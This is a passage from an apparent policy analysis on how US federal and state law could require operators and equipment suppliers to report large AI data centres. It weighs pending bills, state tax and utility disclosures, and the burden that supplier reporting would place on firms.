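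The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would create a licensing system that required companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A data centre could be finished long before its owner applied for approval.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing information about equipment. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit the "inputs" to frontier models. Computing power is the most obvious input, and an official enforcing a limit on it would want to know about every large site. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could ask about these sites, but supplier reports would help show whether the answers were complete. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*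 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise describes duties for frontier labs, including safety frameworks and incident reports.

Some other bills reach further up the supply chain, but only as far as chips. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress had a section on the oversight of certain integrated circuits and rented computing. S. 2938, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require a plan with proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and they could conveniently add a clause on equipment then.

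### What a state could do

Some states already make data centres disclose their electricity plans. Under a 2025 Texas law, a new customer that wants 75 megawatts or more must tell its utility about its on-site backup generators and any similar request it has made elsewhere in the state. The second disclosure helps planners avoid counting the same project twice, but neither disclosure identifies the equipment's supplier.

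Virginia exempts large data centres from sales tax on their computers and related equipment, including chillers and backup generators. To buy a chiller tax-free, the data centre normally gives the seller an exemption certificate, which already identifies the order as one for a data centre. Virginia could make the exemption depend on the buyer reporting its equipment orders. This would avoid any argument about the state's power over distant suppliers, but it would miss buyers that don't claim the exemption.

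A state could probably impose the reporting duty directly on an out-of-state supplier for equipment delivered in the state. A 2010 Colorado law required online retailers that did not collect the state's sales tax to report their Colorado customers' names, addresses and total purchases to the state. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2016, rejecting the claim that it burdened interstate commerce. Two years later, the Supreme Court allowed states to make sellers collect sales tax even if they had no physical presence there. Ohio could therefore require a Georgia factory to report the transformers it sells to an Ohio site, as long as Ohio factories had the same duty.

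Ohio could not demand the same factory's sales to Texas, because courts remain hostile to state laws that directly regulate transactions taking place wholly elsewhere. Texas would also struggle to collect a penalty from the Korean manufacturer in order C if it had no American assets. A state law would give only a local picture, and a developer could avoid it by moving its site to the next state. Federal law would probably not block such a state law. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three AI bills would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have blocked some state rules, but only those on AI developers.

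### The case against a new law

Most heavy electrical equipment has nothing to do with AI. A steel mill, a wind farm and a utility replacing an old transformer would all have to file under the clauses above. Congress could shorten the form for them by letting a buyer declare that the site will have no large computing load. The agency would then have to either rely on that declaration or check it, and developers that wanted to hide a site would have the strongest reason to file a false one.

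Operators also know how many chips a site has and whether it trains models, while a transformer maker can only repeat what the buyer wrote. H.R. 9183, which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June, shows how simple an operator's duty could be. It would require any facility above 50 megawatts that houses AI infrastructure to report annually to the EPA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential business information. An operator could face a penalty if its report was six months overdue, though the bill sets no amount.

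That bill is about environmental impact, and an annual report on a working site arrives years after the site's turbines were ordered. But Congress could avoid this delay by making operators report planned sites, as the Data Center Oversight Act would. Supplier reports would then be useful mainly for catching operators that had failed to report. Few operators could expect to escape detection for long, since a site of several hundred megawatts needs permits and a grid connection or a fuel supply, and is visible from space.

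Congress would therefore do better to put the duty on operators first and use suppliers' data to check operators' reports. BIS could run a one-time survey of large equipment delivered over the previous two years, and EIA could compare the delivery sites with the data centres that had reported to it. EIA, rather than BIS, would have to make the comparison if it had promised data centres to use their answers only for statistics. If the comparison revealed several large AI sites that no operator had reported, Congress would have a good reason to make the suppliers' duty permanent. Finding none would make the extra paperwork for utilities and factories hard to defend.
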